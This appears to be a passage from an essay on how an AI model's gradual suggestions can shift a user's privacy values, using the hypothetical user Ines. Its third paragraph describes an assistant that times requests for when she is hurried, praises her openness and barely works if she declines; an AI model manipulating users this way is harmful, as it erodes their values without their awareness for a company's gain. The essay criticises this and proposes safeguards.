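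Ines's early decisions may not reflect any change in her values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) criticises AI systems that treat privacy as a fixed set of preferences. Tzeng and Dignum point out that people often make short-term compromises but tend to return to their values over time. Ines might share her location while her mother is ill and intend to stop afterwards. If the assistant records this as her new preference, it will base its next suggestion on a change that hasn't happened yet. Once her values begin to change, she will judge each suggestion by a standard that earlier ones have lowered, as Gandhi did with his pills.

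The five years could go well or badly. In the good version, the assistant explains who can see her data, and she reads an independent audit showing that the company deletes it after a week. Twice she turns sharing off for a month, then turns it back on because she misses it. The original Ines would have accepted most of her reasons. Much of the 60-point fall may even be a change of belief, if she worries less about privacy because she has learned that there is less to fear.

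In another version, the assistant makes its suggestions when Ines is in a hurry and praises her for being open. The company sells what it learns about her, and the assistant barely works if she turns sharing off. She again approves sixty suggestions, and her concern falls just as slowly. But she doesn't know what is influencing her, she can't easily stop, and her reasons for approving have little to do with whether sharing is safe. A real case would probably mix the two versions, since a company can profit from a service that people have good reasons to like.

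Because the change is slow, Ines has five years to reflect on it, but very little to notice at any one time. If her answers to a questionnaire vary by 5 points from one occasion to the next, she can't detect a one-point fall by comparing this month with last month. Compared with her first answers, her score would be down about 12 points after a year, which might be chance, and about 24 after two years, which almost certainly wouldn't be. If the assistant had asked for the whole change on the first day, she would have seen what was at stake without a questionnaire, and would probably have refused.

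In the experiment with faces, people who judged the faces alone chose "sad" 57 per cent of the time in their first block and 52 per cent in later blocks, so they corrected much of their bias without help. People who worked with the biased program became more biased over time. This suggests that time helps people correct a bias if nothing keeps reinforcing it, although judging faces is much simpler than deciding how much privacy matters. Ines might therefore learn more from a month without the assistant than from another year of thinking about privacy while she uses it.

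She would also need a record of what she used to think. An assistant's running estimate of her values is a poor record. If the assistant replaces a tenth of the estimate each month, her original values make up less than a tenth of it after 22 months. If it updates more slowly, it may hold her back from changes she has good reasons to make. A better design would store her answers separately, with their dates, and show them to her once a year so that she could decide whether she had learned something or had only got used to sharing.
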